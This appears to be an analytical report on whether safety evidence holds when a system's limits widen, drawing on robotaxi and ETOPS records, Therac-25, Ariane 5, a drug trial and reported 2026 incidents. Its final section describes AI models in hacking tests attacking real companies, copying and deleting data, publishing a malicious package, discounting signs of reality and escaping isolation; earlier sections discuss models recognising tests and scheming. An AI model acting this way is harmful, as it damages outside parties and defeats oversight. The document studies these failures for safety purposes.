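
*Bounding eval awareness* proposes letting trusted people explore in ways that would be unsafe for an untrusted model. A red team, a group of experts who deliberately look for weaknesses, would work in a mixture of mock tests and mock deployments and try to tell them apart. The mock deployments can offer the same dangerous access as real ones, such as the ability to submit jobs to a computing cluster and explore the internet, because the developer trusts the experts with it. If the experts cannot tell the settings apart, that is some evidence that a model of roughly expert ability could not either.

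For this to work, the team has to be at least as good as the model at finding evidence and at interpreting it. According to the post, skilled people should compete well at finding it. Interpreting it is harder, because language models can infer surprising things about a text's origin from a short passage. The post therefore proposes training a classifier, built on the model itself, to label the team's transcripts as test or deployment. The main gap it identifies is that a model might use its inferences to decide where to look next, whereas the classifier sees only what the team chose to examine.

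The post compares the proposal with three alternatives:

| Who tries to tell the settings apart | Strength of the evidence | Safety | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| A classifier that sees only the prompt | Weak | Completely safe | Cheap |
| A weaker model already in use | Somewhat stronger | Slightly risky | Fairly cheap |
| A human red team with a trained classifier | An upper bound, if the team is good enough | Safe | Expensive |
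| The untrusted model | A direct measurement | Maximum risk | Fairly cheap |

Some differences between people and models make the result more conservative. People may notice signs of a test that a model could not, such as simulated users replying too quickly or a software package that went out of date yesterday. If the team still cannot tell the test from a real deployment, the model is even less likely to.

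A more serious problem, raised in a comment on the post, is that a system may need only one unmistakable opportunity, and a popular model might have a billion interactions. By the zero-failure rule, if the team finds nothing recognizable in 300 representative mock deployments, the developer can be 95% confident that no more than about 1% of deployments are recognizable. With a billion interactions, that could still be about ten million. The proposal is therefore much better suited to a narrow use, such as maintaining one company's systems, than to a general model open to the public.

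The authors do not expect the method to work for systems far beyond human ability. They also accept that it cannot rule out scheming, in which a system behaves well to gain trust while pursuing other aims, because such a system might rely on some other difference between testing and deployment.

Testers can also start from real situations instead of inventing convincing ones. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* uses this approach to forecast how often a model will misbehave after release. Using real situations should remove many signs that a test is artificial, but past usage includes only what developers allowed earlier models to do. If a developer is about to grant a power that no earlier model had, there are no records of its use.

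### When the argument applies

The argument applies only to a system that can recognize at least some dangerous settings and behaves differently when it does. The usual explanation for this behaviour is that the system has aims its developers do not share and acts on them only when doing so is worthwhile. Kovařík and co-authors note that whether the system "really" has goals makes no practical difference, as long as it acts as if it did.

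A system can't behave differently in testing and deployment on the basis of a distinction it can't detect. For example, a program that classifies skin images receives the same kind of picture in a test as in a clinic, so it has no way to detect a test and behave well only then. Its test results may still not carry over to the clinic if the mix of patients is different there.

If a system can tell testing from deployment but behaves the same way in both, its ability to tell them apart is mostly harmless. But as with Liu's two policies, a system that would behave worse in deployment may look just as good during testing. The developer does not have to show that the model's aims are like a person's, however. Carlsmith (2025), in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, argues that AIs with alien motivations can still follow instructions safely on the inputs that matter.

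A test of a well-behaved system can still be uninformative if the system recognizes that it is a test. *Deployment Awareness Matters More Than Evaluation Awareness* gives the example of an expert analyst asked to advise on an invented crisis in which the trade figures don't add up. The analyst may be unable to give a meaningful answer because no real situation fits the facts. A capable model could have the same trouble, and its answer would be weak evidence of how it would handle a real crisis.

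A model's behaviour can also depend on the setting without any hidden aims. Santos-Grueiro's fine-tuned model, for example, treated announced evaluations differently without needing a plan to do so. Testers who vary the cues are more likely to find this kind of fault than one the system is trying to hide.

The company with the maintenance agent can decide what to test without first determining its model's goals. For each power it plans to grant, it can ask how easily it could stage a convincing simulation of the agent using that power. A single purchase or the deletion of a few records is fairly easy to simulate, so good test results there deserve considerable weight. Months of unsupervised work on live customer accounts would be far harder to simulate, so the company should keep some of the restrictions on that work or find evidence that does not come from the agent's behaviour in tests.

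## Records from vehicles and aircraft whose limits were widened

Operators of driverless cars and twin-engine airliners have lifted restrictions in stages, and regulators have collected reports of what went wrong. These records come from real use, so nobody had to stage a convincing test. But the operators chose when and where to take most of the steps, so the records look better than they would if the steps had been chosen at random.

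### Waymo's expansion

Waymo first opened its driverless taxis to the public in Phoenix in 2020. It added San Francisco in 2022, Los Angeles in 2023, Austin on a small scale in 2024 and Atlanta in 2025. It began taking public passengers on freeways only in November 2025, in Phoenix, Los Angeles and the San Francisco Bay Area.

Waymo reports on its public safety page that its cars drove 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026. The table shows how many crashes per million miles injured anyone, inside or outside the car, regardless of who was at fault.

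| Area | Waymo's miles (millions) | Waymo's rate | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 92.1 | 0.56 | 1.95 | −71% |
| San Francisco | 82.4 | 0.67 | 6.71 | −90% |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 0.86 | 2.49 | −65% |
| Austin | 21.1 | 0.52 | 3.25 | −84% |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 0.81 | 6.44 | −87% |
| All | 271.3 | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |

The human rate is more than three times as high in San Francisco as in Phoenix, but Waymo's rate is only a fifth higher. Across all five areas, Waymo's highest rate is less than twice its lowest. The percentages in the last column therefore depend more on how dangerous human driving is in each place than on how well Waymo drives there. This is fairly good evidence that the service's safety carried over from one city to the next.

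The result has also been stable over time. According to *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026), a peer-reviewed comparison at 7.1 million miles found 80% fewer injury crashes than the human benchmark. Waymo reported an 82% reduction at about 170 million miles, and the figure is the same now, after roughly 100 million more. If the reduction on those added miles had been only 60%, the overall figure would have fallen to about 74%.

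Serious injuries are rarer, so there is less evidence about them. Waymo's cars had about three crashes that seriously injured or killed someone, where the benchmark predicts about 58. The company lists a 100% reduction for Atlanta, but the benchmark predicts only about 1.9 such crashes there, and average human drivers would have had a 15% chance of having none. Waymo does not report deaths separately because its cars have driven too few miles to detect a difference.

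The advantage also varies greatly by type of crash. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks*, divided crashes over 56.7 million miles into eleven types and found the largest reduction in collisions between vehicles at intersections. Waymo's latest data include 15 injury crashes of this type, compared with 404 expected from the benchmark. There were 88 front-to-rear injury crashes compared with 169 expected, a reduction of only 48%.

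The overall 82% is weak evidence about freeways, because much of it comes from intersection crashes and freeways have no ordinary intersections. Waymo's comparison covers only surface streets, since the company has too few freeway miles to analyse. In a June 2026 update, Waymo said its safety performance "remained robust" as it added airports, a wider Bay Area service and Atlanta. That is a reasonable reading of the data for those steps, but the data do not yet cover the move to freeways, which probably changed driving conditions most.

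### What the human benchmark includes

A company that expands into busier streets should expect more crashes even if its cars drive as well as before. To allow for this, Waymo starts with state records of police-reported crashes and of the miles that people drive in the same counties. It keeps only passenger vehicles and leaves out freeways. Then it reweights the human rate by place. If *w*ᵢ is the share of Waymo's miles in area *i*, and *r*ᵢ is the human crash rate there, the benchmark is

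*B* = Σ *w*ᵢ*r*ᵢ.

Suppose that human drivers have six injury crashes per million miles in a city centre and two in the suburbs, and do 20% of their driving in the centre. Their average is 2.8. If a taxi fleet does 70% of its driving in the centre, the human benchmark for the same mix is 4.8. A fleet with 1.4 crashes per million miles is 50% safer than the human average and 71% safer than the adjusted benchmark. The adjusted comparison is fairer, but it also makes any fleet that works mainly in city centres look safer.

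Waymo also raises the human injury rate to allow for the 32% of injury crashes that nobody reports to the police. Without this correction, its overall reduction would be about 74% instead of 82%. The 32% is a national estimate, and the true share may differ between cities. Crash rates are higher late at night, but the benchmark does not adjust for time of day because the mileage records are annual averages. None of the cities has much snow, so the comparison does not cover driving in snow.

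The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that American car insurers fund, made its own comparison in *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), which covers about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. The researchers counted only the 64 crashes that a person would typically report to the police. That is 1.28 per million miles, 68% fewer than the 4.06 for human drivers given in TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026).

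IIHS found larger differences between cities than Waymo reported. The crash rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 4% higher, though Waymo had driven few miles there. IIHS counted crashes that damaged only property and covered an earlier period, so its results do not contradict Waymo's. But anyone extrapolating from Phoenix to San Francisco, the next city to open, would have expected about twice the reduction IIHS found.

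Insurance claims provide a further check because they do not depend on police reports. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) describes a study of 25.3 million miles driven by Waymo vehicles, which had 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer bodily injury claims than drivers in general. Compared with newer cars with modern driver assistance, the reductions were 86% and 90%.

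### Removing the person in the car

Removing the safety driver changes who catches the errors, and the record on this change is less consistent than the record on expanding to a new city. Chen and Shladover (2024), in *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems*, compared crashes of all severities in San Francisco. Cruise was a robotaxi company owned by General Motors.

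| Group | Miles | Crashes per million miles |
|---|---|---|
| Uber, with human drivers | 139.0 million | 15.5 |
| Automated cars with a safety driver | 9.2 million | 15.7 |
| Waymo, driverless pilot | 995,000 | 14.1 |
| Cruise, driverless pilot | 461,000 | 58.6 |
| Cruise, driverless deployment | 266,000 | 63.9 |

As a forecast, the supervised rate of 15.7 would have been about right for Waymo but too low by a factor of four for Cruise. Cruise had about 44 crashes in its two driverless periods, where that rate predicts about 11, so chance is not a plausible explanation. Because the supervised rate combines several companies, it doesn't show how much Cruise's own rate changed when it removed the drivers, or whether Cruise was already worse than the others.

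Tesla's robotaxi service has gone through the same change more recently. It began in Austin in June 2025 with a safety monitor in each car. In January 2026 Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, announced rides without one. But in March, Electrek (2026) reported that only one of the roughly 35 cars operating in the city had no monitor. That car was limited to a small section of the service area. Bonk (2026) reported in *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised* that the whole Austin fleet appeared to be unsupervised by late August.

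The main evidence from the period with monitors is a set of crash reports to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator. Tesla at first withheld the crash descriptions as confidential. After Tesla released them, Electrek judged in *Tesla finally reveals what happened in 17 ‘Robotaxi’ crashes* that the automated system was not at fault in most of the 17, but that some were concerning. At least two happened while a remote operator was driving and a monitor sat behind the wheel, according to Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis*. The number of crashes is therefore not a reliable count of the software's errors.

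Tesla told investors in July 2026 that its cars had driven more than 380,000 unsupervised miles (without monitors) with "zero notable incidents" (Compton, 2026, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with 'zero notable incidents'*). The federal filing for mid-June to mid-July lists two incidents involving unsupervised cars. *Tesla Robotaxi caused no crashes or accidents in a month* (Alvarez, 2026) reports that in both, a human driver hit a stationary Tesla and nobody was hurt.

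These numbers rule out a disastrous crash rate, but the clean record is weak evidence that the cars are safer than people. At the IIHS human rate of 4.06 police-reportable crashes per million miles, average drivers would have about a 21% chance of completing 380,000 miles without such a crash. The website Live in the Future used a different benchmark and put the chance at 35%. By the zero-failure rule, about 740,000 miles without a police-reportable crash would give 95% confidence that the cars are no worse than people, if the IIHS rate suits the streets where Tesla operates.

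Tesla's robotaxis had passed a million unsupervised miles by early September, according to *Tesla announces Robotaxi has driven 1 million unsupervised miles* (Dow, 2026). In December Tesla announced 10 million "autonomous" miles, but *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles* (Kothari) notes that this total may include supervised driving. Even if all 10 million miles were unsupervised and free of serious injuries, average human drivers in Austin would have about an 18% chance of matching that record, based on Waymo's benchmark for the city.

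Tesla also cannot add the supervised miles to the unsupervised ones to get a larger sample, because monitors prevent some crashes. Electrek made this point in March and inferred that the unsupervised crash rate must be even higher than the reported one. That would follow if the software and the streets had stayed the same, but Tesla could have changed both before removing the monitors.

Supervised driving can also look worse than unsupervised driving. Webtekno's *Tesla'nın Robotaksileri İçin İlk İki Ay Pek de İyi Geçmedi* reports that Tesla's newer Cybercab had eight crashes in the two months after its launch in Austin. Four happened in driverless service, at about 8 km/h or less. The two with reported injuries happened in high-speed trials with a test driver aboard. A company can test a car in harder conditions when a driver is aboard, which raises the supervised crash rate, but the driver's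 interventions also prevent some crashes. Without more detail, nobody can tell which effect is larger.

*Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) used simulation to identify collisions that trained operators had prevented over 6.1 million miles, and counted them along with the actual ones. The only collision in which the Waymo car ran into the back of another vehicle was simulated, so a count of actual crashes would have missed it.

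Cars can still receive human help after the monitor is removed. Waymo's cars, for example, can request advice from remote staff in confusing situations. *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), from a newsletter critical of Tesla, says that the latest federal crash reports include five interventions by remote operators, and that robotaxi crashes rose faster than miles driven. Safety records from cars without a monitor therefore still reflect some human help, though less than before.

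### Faults that appeared after expansion

Vehicles with a low injury rate can still have a dangerous fault that has not yet hurt anyone. American drivers must stop for a school bus that has its stop sign out. In October 2025, NHTSA opened an investigation after a Waymo car in Atlanta drove around a stopped bus as children were getting off. The school district in Austin then reported that Waymo cars had illegally passed its buses 19 times since the start of the school year, some of them after Waymo had updated its software to fix the problem. In December, Waymo recalled the software on about 3,000 vehicles. US law counts a software update that corrects a safety defect as a recall.

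Waymo had driven more than 100 million miles by then, with an injury rate far below that of human drivers. None of the Austin incidents injured anyone, so they would not have appeared in a comparison of injury crashes. The district found them because it had cameras on its buses. It is unclear whether expansion caused the fault or only exposed it, since cars running the same software might have made the same error in earlier cities without anyone recording it.

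Waymo also issued a recall over cars that drove onto flooded roads. A fleet can drive for months in a dry city without encountering a flooded road, in which case its record there provides almost no evidence about whether the cars will stop for one.

### Raising a speed limit by regulation

In these cases the company decided when to expand, within the limits of its permits. UN Regulation 157 instead sets conditions in advance. It covers automated lane keeping, in which a Level 3 system steers, accelerates and brakes within a lane until it asks the driver to take over. The version that countries adopted in 2020 in practice limited the system to motorway traffic jams, because it capped the speed at 60 km/h and allowed use only on roads that exclude pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between the two directions of traffic.

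An amendment that took effect in January 2023 raised the cap to 130 km/h and allowed automated lane changes. A maker can declare a higher top speed only if the car's sensors have a long enough detection range, with a minimum of 46 metres at 60 km/h and 150 metres at 130 km/h. A car that brakes at 5 m/s² from 130 km/h needs about 130 metres to stop, so a 150-metre range leaves roughly half a second to react.

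The original version also stated which collisions the car must avoid when a slower vehicle cuts in. If *v* is the difference in speed in metres per second, the system had to avoid a crash whenever the time to collision, at the moment the other vehicle entered the lane, was more than

*v*/(2 × 6) + 0.35 seconds.

For a speed difference of 20 km/h, this is about 0.8 seconds. Approval authorities also audit the maker's safety analysis and test the car on a track and on public roads. After approval, the maker must report critical incidents.

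The regulation requires a maker applying for 130 km/h to provide evidence at that speed, not a certain number of safe miles at 60. This avoids assuming that results at 60 km/h still hold at 130, but only for hazards that the tests include. Mercedes-Benz received the first approval in Germany under the regulation in 2021. In December 2024 it won approval for 95 km/h, less than the rules allowed, when driving in the right-hand lane behind another vehicle. Level 3 cars are still very rare, according to IIHS, so their crash record cannot yet show whether the higher speeds are as safe as the lower ones.

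### Flying further from an airport

Twin-engine airliners have a longer record, and the rule for widening their limits did rely on past operation. From 1953, American regulations kept them within 60 minutes of a suitable airport, measured at the speed they could fly on one engine. Jet engines later became much more reliable. In 1985 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) began allowing longer distances under extended-range twin-engine operations (ETOPS) rules. Each extension required a lower rate of in-flight engine shutdowns across the worldwide fleet with that combination of aircraft and engine.

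| Maximum distance from an airport | FAA rule | Shutdowns per 1,000 engine hours |
|---|---|---|
| 120 minutes | 1985 | About 0.05 |
| 180 minutes | 1988 | About 0.02 |
| More than 180 minutes | 2007 | About 0.01 |

Under the 1988 guidance, a new combination of aircraft and engine normally needed 250,000 engine hours in service before approval. An airline needed a year's experience with the combination before flying up to 120 minutes from an airport, and another year at 120 minutes before going to 180. The FAA also reviewed systems that have more to do on a longer diversion, such as cargo fire suppression, which has to last for the whole flight to the airport plus 15 minutes.

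A simplified calculation shows why the thresholds fall as the distance grows. Let λ be the shutdown rate per engine hour, *T* the length of the flight in hours and *D* the longest diversion. If the engines fail independently, the chance of losing one and then the other during the diversion is about

2λ*T* × λ*D* = 2λ²*TD*.

On a ten-hour flight in a twin-engine aircraft, the calculated chance of losing one engine and then the other during a two-hour diversion is one in 10 million, at 0.05 shutdowns per 1,000 hours. With a three-hour diversion and 0.02 shutdowns per 1,000 hours, it is about one in 42 million. The calculated risk falls by about three-quarters even though the diversion is 50% longer, because the risk is proportional to the square of the shutdown rate.

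A low rate of single-engine shutdowns suggests that losing both engines is unlikely only if the engines fail independently. In 2001 an Air Transat Airbus A330 lost both engines over the Atlantic after a fuel leak and glided to the Azores. Everyone on board survived. Because one cause can stop both engines, ETOPS rules also restrict having the same mechanic do the same work on both during one maintenance visit.

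Regulators also accepted tests in place of a service record. The Boeing 777 entered service in 1995 already approved for 180 minutes. Boeing and its engine supplier had put the engine through 3,000 simulated flights and the aircraft through 1,000 flight cycles. The tests could replace the service record because engineers knew from earlier twin-engine aircraft which failures to look for.

### How far the records generalize

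Companies generally expand first where they expect to succeed. Waymo's five established markets have little snow, and Tesla's first unsupervised car stayed in a small part of Austin. The public record also leaves out most expansions that companies considered and rejected. A run of successful expansions therefore overstates the chance that an arbitrary expansion would succeed. It is better evidence about the next expansion that the same company judges ready.

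The software also changed between steps. Waymo combines all its releases in one figure because splitting the miles would leave too few for each version. Its good results in Atlanta may mean that the evidence from Phoenix transferred, or that the company improved the software before expanding there. The difference matters a great deal to anyone asking whether one version's test results will hold under wider conditions. Waymo presents its crash data mainly as a check on its process for deciding when a release is ready, and the data support that use better than they support the claim that results from a particular test transfer.

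ETOPS comes closest to a clear case of safety evidence still holding after limits are widened. Engine shutdowns are definite events, common enough to count, and they are defined the same way whether the aircraft is one hour or three from an airport. Engines operate mostly the same way over the ocean as over land, so allowing flights farther from an airport mainly changed the consequences of a failure, not its cause. If shutdowns rise above the threshold, airlines have to look for a common cause, which they can do only because they report each shutdown.

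Driverless cars have a measurable crash rate too, but a new city or a freeway can change both the causes of crashes and their consequences. Reporting is also weaker. NHTSA told Tesla in *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025) that it had identified numerous crash reports filed several months or more after the crash. IIHS notes that federal rules require companies to report crashes but not the miles they drive, and that only Waymo volunteered its driverless mileage for the years IIHS studied. A regulator could not use the federal crash reports alone to calculate, for any robotaxi company, the kind of rate the FAA required before it let a twin-engine aircraft fly an hour farther from land.

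## Accident reports: systems that left the conditions they were tested in

Fleet records can show how often a system fails, but they rarely explain a failure in detail. Accident investigators trace the causes of a single failure, which sometimes include the loss of a restriction that had prevented accidents earlier. Well-documented cases come from radiotherapy, spaceflight, medicine and the testing of AI models.

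### A radiotherapy machine without its interlocks

The Therac-25 was a computer-controlled machine that treated cancer with beams of electrons or X-rays. Between June 1985 and January 1987 it gave six patients massive overdoses, some of them fatal. Leveson and Turner reconstructed the events from public documents in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (1993).

The manufacturer of the Therac-25, Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), had helped to build two earlier machines, the Therac-6 and Therac-20. The software in those machines mainly added convenience to hardware that could work without it. Both machines also had the usual interlocks, which are circuits and mechanical devices that stop the beam if the machine is set up wrongly. For the Therac-25, AECL reused some of the older software but left out some of the interlocks, relying on software to stop the beam instead.

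One of the faults appeared in Tyler, Texas, in March 1986. An operator typed "x" for X-rays, then quickly corrected it to "e" for electrons. The machine took about eight seconds to set its magnets, and the software could miss a change typed during that time. The patient received an estimated 16,500 to 25,000 rads instead of the prescribed 180. The hospital had treated more than 500 patients with the machine by then, and its operators had become fast typists, which made the fault more likely to appear.

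The Therac-20 had the same software error as the Therac-25. At a radiotherapy centre in Chicago, new students often tripped the machine's fuses and breakers, sometimes three times a week. The trips then stopped for months as the students learned the controls. After the Therac-25 accidents in Texas, a physicist at the Chicago centre traced the trips to the error. It was only a nuisance on the Therac-20 because separate circuits kept the beam from turning on.

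The older machine's record therefore reflected the software and the interlocks together, just as a supervised test measures an agent together with its approver. The blown fuses were evidence of how often the software went wrong on its own, but nobody had interpreted them that way. The two machines shared a fault but had different protection, so comparing them gives unusually good evidence that the interlocks had been preventing harm.

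*The Therac-25 Incidents* points out that AECL's first safety analysis left out software errors, although nearly all responsibility for safety rested on the software. In a later account, *Medical Devices*, Leveson writes that the software worked tens of thousands of times before it overdosed anyone. By the zero-failure rule, even 30,000 clean treatments would not rule out an overdose rate of one in 10,000.

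AECL did not find the fault after the early accidents. After the second one, its engineers could not reproduce the problem, suspected a faulty switch and redesigned that part of the machine. The company then said the machine was at least 100,000 times safer. Four of the six overdoses happened after that claim. AECL's eventual corrections included a hardware circuit that could shut off the beam independently of the software, which restored some of the missing protection.

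Leveson notes that nobody officially investigated the accidents, so information about how AECL developed and checked the software is incomplete. The evidence about the shared fault is stronger than any explanation of why the company trusted the software so much.

### A rocket that gained speed faster

Coding errors like those in the Therac-25 are unusual, according to Leveson and Turner. Most computer-related accidents come from faulty requirements, such as a failure to allow for some condition in the environment. The first flight of Europe's Ariane 5 rocket, on 4 June 1996, is an example. The rocket broke up about 40 seconds after the start of its flight sequence.

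The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traces the loss to the inertial reference system, which measures the rocket's movement. The engineers had taken its design almost unchanged from Ariane 4, a successful earlier rocket. The failure happened in the following steps:

1. One routine aligned the system before lift-off. It kept running for about 40 seconds of flight because Ariane 4 crews sometimes needed to restart a countdown quickly. On Ariane 5 it served no purpose after lift-off.
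2. The routine calculated a number related to horizontal speed and converted it to a 16-bit integer, which cannot exceed 32,767.
3. Ariane 5 built up horizontal speed about five times as fast as Ariane 4. The number became too large, the conversion failed and the system shut down.
4. The backup system, which ran the same software, had already shut down for the same reason a fraction of a second earlier.
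5. The main computer treated a diagnostic message from the failed system as flight data. It swung the engine nozzles to correct an error that did not exist, and the rocket veered off course and broke apart.

The engineers had known that seven variables could cause this kind of error. They protected four and left three unprotected, including the one that failed, partly to limit the load on the processor. They reasoned that the unprotected variables were physically limited or had a large safety margin, which was true of Ariane 4.

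The restriction was Ariane 4's flight path, which had always kept the number small. Nobody had imposed it as a safety limit, so moving the software to a faster rocket removed it without anyone having to approve its removal. The earlier record showed that the software worked at Ariane 4's speeds. Another hundred Ariane 4 launches would have added no evidence about higher speeds, because none of them would have reached those speeds.

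This fault was easy to expose, unlike the unsafe policy in Liu's argument. When engineers later ran the software with the trajectory from the failed flight, the simulation reproduced the failure. But the project partners had agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the system's specification, and their full simulations used a stand-in for the real unit. They used the stand-in partly because they considered the unit already qualified, so trust in earlier results helped to justify skipping a test that could have exposed the fault.

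In ESA's *The Inquiry Board's Recommendations*, the board recommended testing the complete system with realistic input data and as much real equipment as possible. The board also recommended that no software function run during flight unless it is needed. A developer can apply this to an agent by removing old tools and permissions before it moves to a new setting, instead of trying to show that each one is still harmless there.

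### A drug trial and the patients outside it

Spironolactone helps people with heart failure but can raise potassium in the blood to dangerous levels. In the Randomized Aldactone Evaluation Study (RALES), a trial published in 1999, it cut the risk of death by 30% in patients with severe heart failure. *Hypotension and Renal Dysfunction* reports severely high potassium in 14 patients on the drug (2%) and 10 on placebo (1%), a difference that could easily be due to chance.

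Two restrictions helped keep those numbers low. The trial excluded people with poor kidney function or high potassium. Its doctors also tested patients' blood every four weeks at first, and could lower the dose or stop the drug. The 2% therefore measured the drug's effect in selected, closely monitored patients.

Ordinary doctors could prescribe the drug without following either rule. *Hypotension and Renal Dysfunction* describes an American study that found a sevenfold increase in prescriptions after the trial. In 31% of cases, the patient's kidney function or potassium level would have ruled them out of RALES. Patients in ordinary care can also be much older. Those in *Heart failure medication after a first hospital admission* had an average age of 78, compared with 65 in the trial.

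*Rates of Hyperkalemia after Publication of the Randomized Aldactone Evaluation Study* (Juurlink et al., 2004) used records from Ontario, Canada, to follow older heart-failure patients taking ACE inhibitors, a standard treatment that can raise potassium.

| Rate per 1,000 patients | 1994 | 2001 |
|---|---|---|
| Spironolactone prescriptions | 34 | 149 |
| Hospital admissions for high potassium | 2.4 | 11.0 |
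| Deaths associated with those admissions | 0.3 | 2.0 |

Prescriptions and admissions both rose more than fourfold. The researchers estimated that there were 560 more admissions and 73 more deaths in hospital in 2001 alone than expected from the earlier trend. They found no significant fall in deaths from all causes or in readmissions for heart failure, so the drug's benefit was not visible in these patients.

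The study compared time periods, so it cannot prove that spironolactone caused any particular death. But the drug is the most likely explanation, because prescriptions jumped immediately after the trial's publication and spironolactone was already known to raise potassium. The Ontario figures cannot separate the effect of treating riskier patients from that of checking them less often.

A study from Tayside, in Scotland, suggests that the checks mattered a great deal. In *Spironolactone use and renal toxicity* (2010), Wei, Struthers and colleagues found that prescriptions there also rose sharply after RALES, but hospital admissions for high potassium did not. They suggested that closer blood monitoring might explain this. If so, doctors in Tayside relaxed the trial's rules about who could take the drug but kept much of the monitoring that caught problems early.

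This is only a comparison of two regions, which could also have differed in doses or in how ill the patients were. How doctors selected patients probably mattered too. *Long-Term Effects of Spironolactone on Kidney Function and Hyperkalemia-Associated Hospitalization* studied people with chronic kidney disease and found 54.8 admissions for high potassium per 1,000 person-years among users of the drug and 18.6 among non-users. Some of this difference may come from the patients themselves, because doctors do not prescribe the drug at random.

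That kind of bias can be large, so evidence from unrestricted use can mislead even when it covers the right population. *Heart failure medication after a first hospital admission* describes an attempt to reproduce RALES with ordinary medical records. The researchers matched patients who took spironolactone with similar patients who did not, and the drug appeared to increase deaths substantially, probably because doctors gave it to sicker people.

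Tayside is the more useful example for a developer who has to widen access before having much evidence about the new users. Admitting new users while keeping the monitoring is usually safer than changing both at once.

### AI models that reached real companies

In 2026 several AI developers disclosed that models had broken into real organizations' computer systems during cybersecurity tests. In a typical test, the model is told to attack a fictional company and find a hidden piece of text called a flag. Developers often run these tests without the safeguards used in the public version.

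Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) described the first cases involving its Claude models, and the company added a fourth in September. The prompts told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access. But Irregular, the company that built the tests, and Anthropic had misunderstood each other about the set-up, and the test machines could reach the live internet. The consequences differed from case to case:

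- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public registry. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model gained access to a security company's database.
- In four runs of one test, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose name nearly matched that of the fictional target. It copied user data and, in at least one run, deleted an account.
- An internal research model broke into an unrelated company's system, then stopped when it recognized that the company was real.
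- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 tried to abandon an impossible task, but a fault in the test software kept it from quitting. It went on to enter an outside system, and tried to quit eight times over the whole run.

The restriction that failed was the network isolation. While it worked, a model could attack anything it could reach without hurting anyone, and such attacks were part of its task. A clean record from these tests measured the models' skill and the quality of the isolation. It provided almost no evidence about whether a model would avoid attacking a real company, because the model couldn't reach one.

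In July, Anthropic called the incidents closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure, in which the model's own tendencies are at fault. It said the models had "arguably reasonably" mistaken real systems for simulated ones. In its September assessment, Anthropic withdrew that explanation and concluded that the models had tended to discount signs that the setting was real. It also called their conduct reckless because they kept pursuing the task when doing so could cause harm.

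The evidence is strongest for Mythos 5. Anthropic showed each result the model had received during the incident to a fresh copy of the model, without the rest of the record. The copies classified 79% of the results as coming from real systems. In its written reasoning during the incident, the model had clearly identified only about 1% as signs of the real internet.

The researchers also replayed the moment just before the model committed to publishing the package. When they added evidence that the setting was real, the share of replays in which the model said it might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it went ahead stayed at about 45%. Bluntly stating that the system was on the public internet stopped the model from publishing the package there, although in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

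Opus 4.7, by contrast, acknowledged in its reasoning that the company was real, but treated it as part of the exercise because the test network could reach it. In effect, it relied on the sandbox's boundary to determine what was allowed, which no longer worked when the boundary failed. Anthropic replayed this case with several changes to the model's input.

| Change to the replayed record | Share of replays in which Opus 4.7 still engaged the real system |
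|---|---|
| None | 69% |
| A record showing a long-established business | 67% |
| A notice on the system that access was not permitted | 23% |
| A note from the operator prohibiting access | 0% |

Most of the remaining 23% only read information. For this model, evidence about permission mattered much more than evidence that the target was real.

Anthropic found no attempt by any of the models to conceal evidence of what they had done, and no sign that they had goals beyond the assigned task. The evidence that they were candid is weaker. When researchers paused Mythos 5's record and asked whether it might be causing real harm, it acknowledged the possibility 13% of the time, and 27% of the time when told that its operators would not read the answer. Analyses of the model's internal activity also hinted that it was less sure than it said, but Anthropic considers that evidence weak.

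All these results warrant caution because Anthropic was investigating its own models, though it has arranged for METR, an independent evaluation organization, to examine the incidents as well. The replays also begin partway through a run that had already gone wrong, so they may overstate how often a model would reach that point.

The missing boundary only partly explains the harm. All four attacks would have been harmless on a closed network, but a careful person who noticed mounting signs of a real target would have stopped to check, and most of these models did not. Isolation had been hiding that weakness, just as the Therac-20's interlocks hid its software fault.

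Anthropic's ordinary safety tests had not revealed the problem either. The company had never tried a hacking exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and could not be solved within the permitted scope. It has since built one, in which Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. In every such run, the model had correctly concluded that at least part of the situation was fake, so Anthropic is cautious about applying the results to the real world.

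### Similar cases at other companies

Meta confirmed in August that its Muse Spark model had hacked another company during a test. Irregular, which ran the test, had accidentally left the model with internet access, according to a company statement quoted by Willison (2026). Xinhua's *Google's Gemini hacks 3 real companies in security test* (2026) reports that Google's model entered the systems of three companies in May, also in tests by Irregular. Google said that it did not consider the behaviour misalignment, and that Gemini stopped after determining that the companies were real.

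These cases show that models from different developers can behave similarly when the boundary fails in the same kind of test. They are weaker evidence of how often boundaries fail, because the same testing company was involved in all of them.

Some models have reached outside systems without such a mistake. Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) contrasts the Meta and Anthropic cases with one at OpenAI, where an agent found its own way out of an isolated test. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that OpenAI's agents coordinated a hack of the AI platform Hugging Face over several days. A restriction that the system can defeat is a poor basis for a safety record, because the record will look clean until the system is capable enough to get out.

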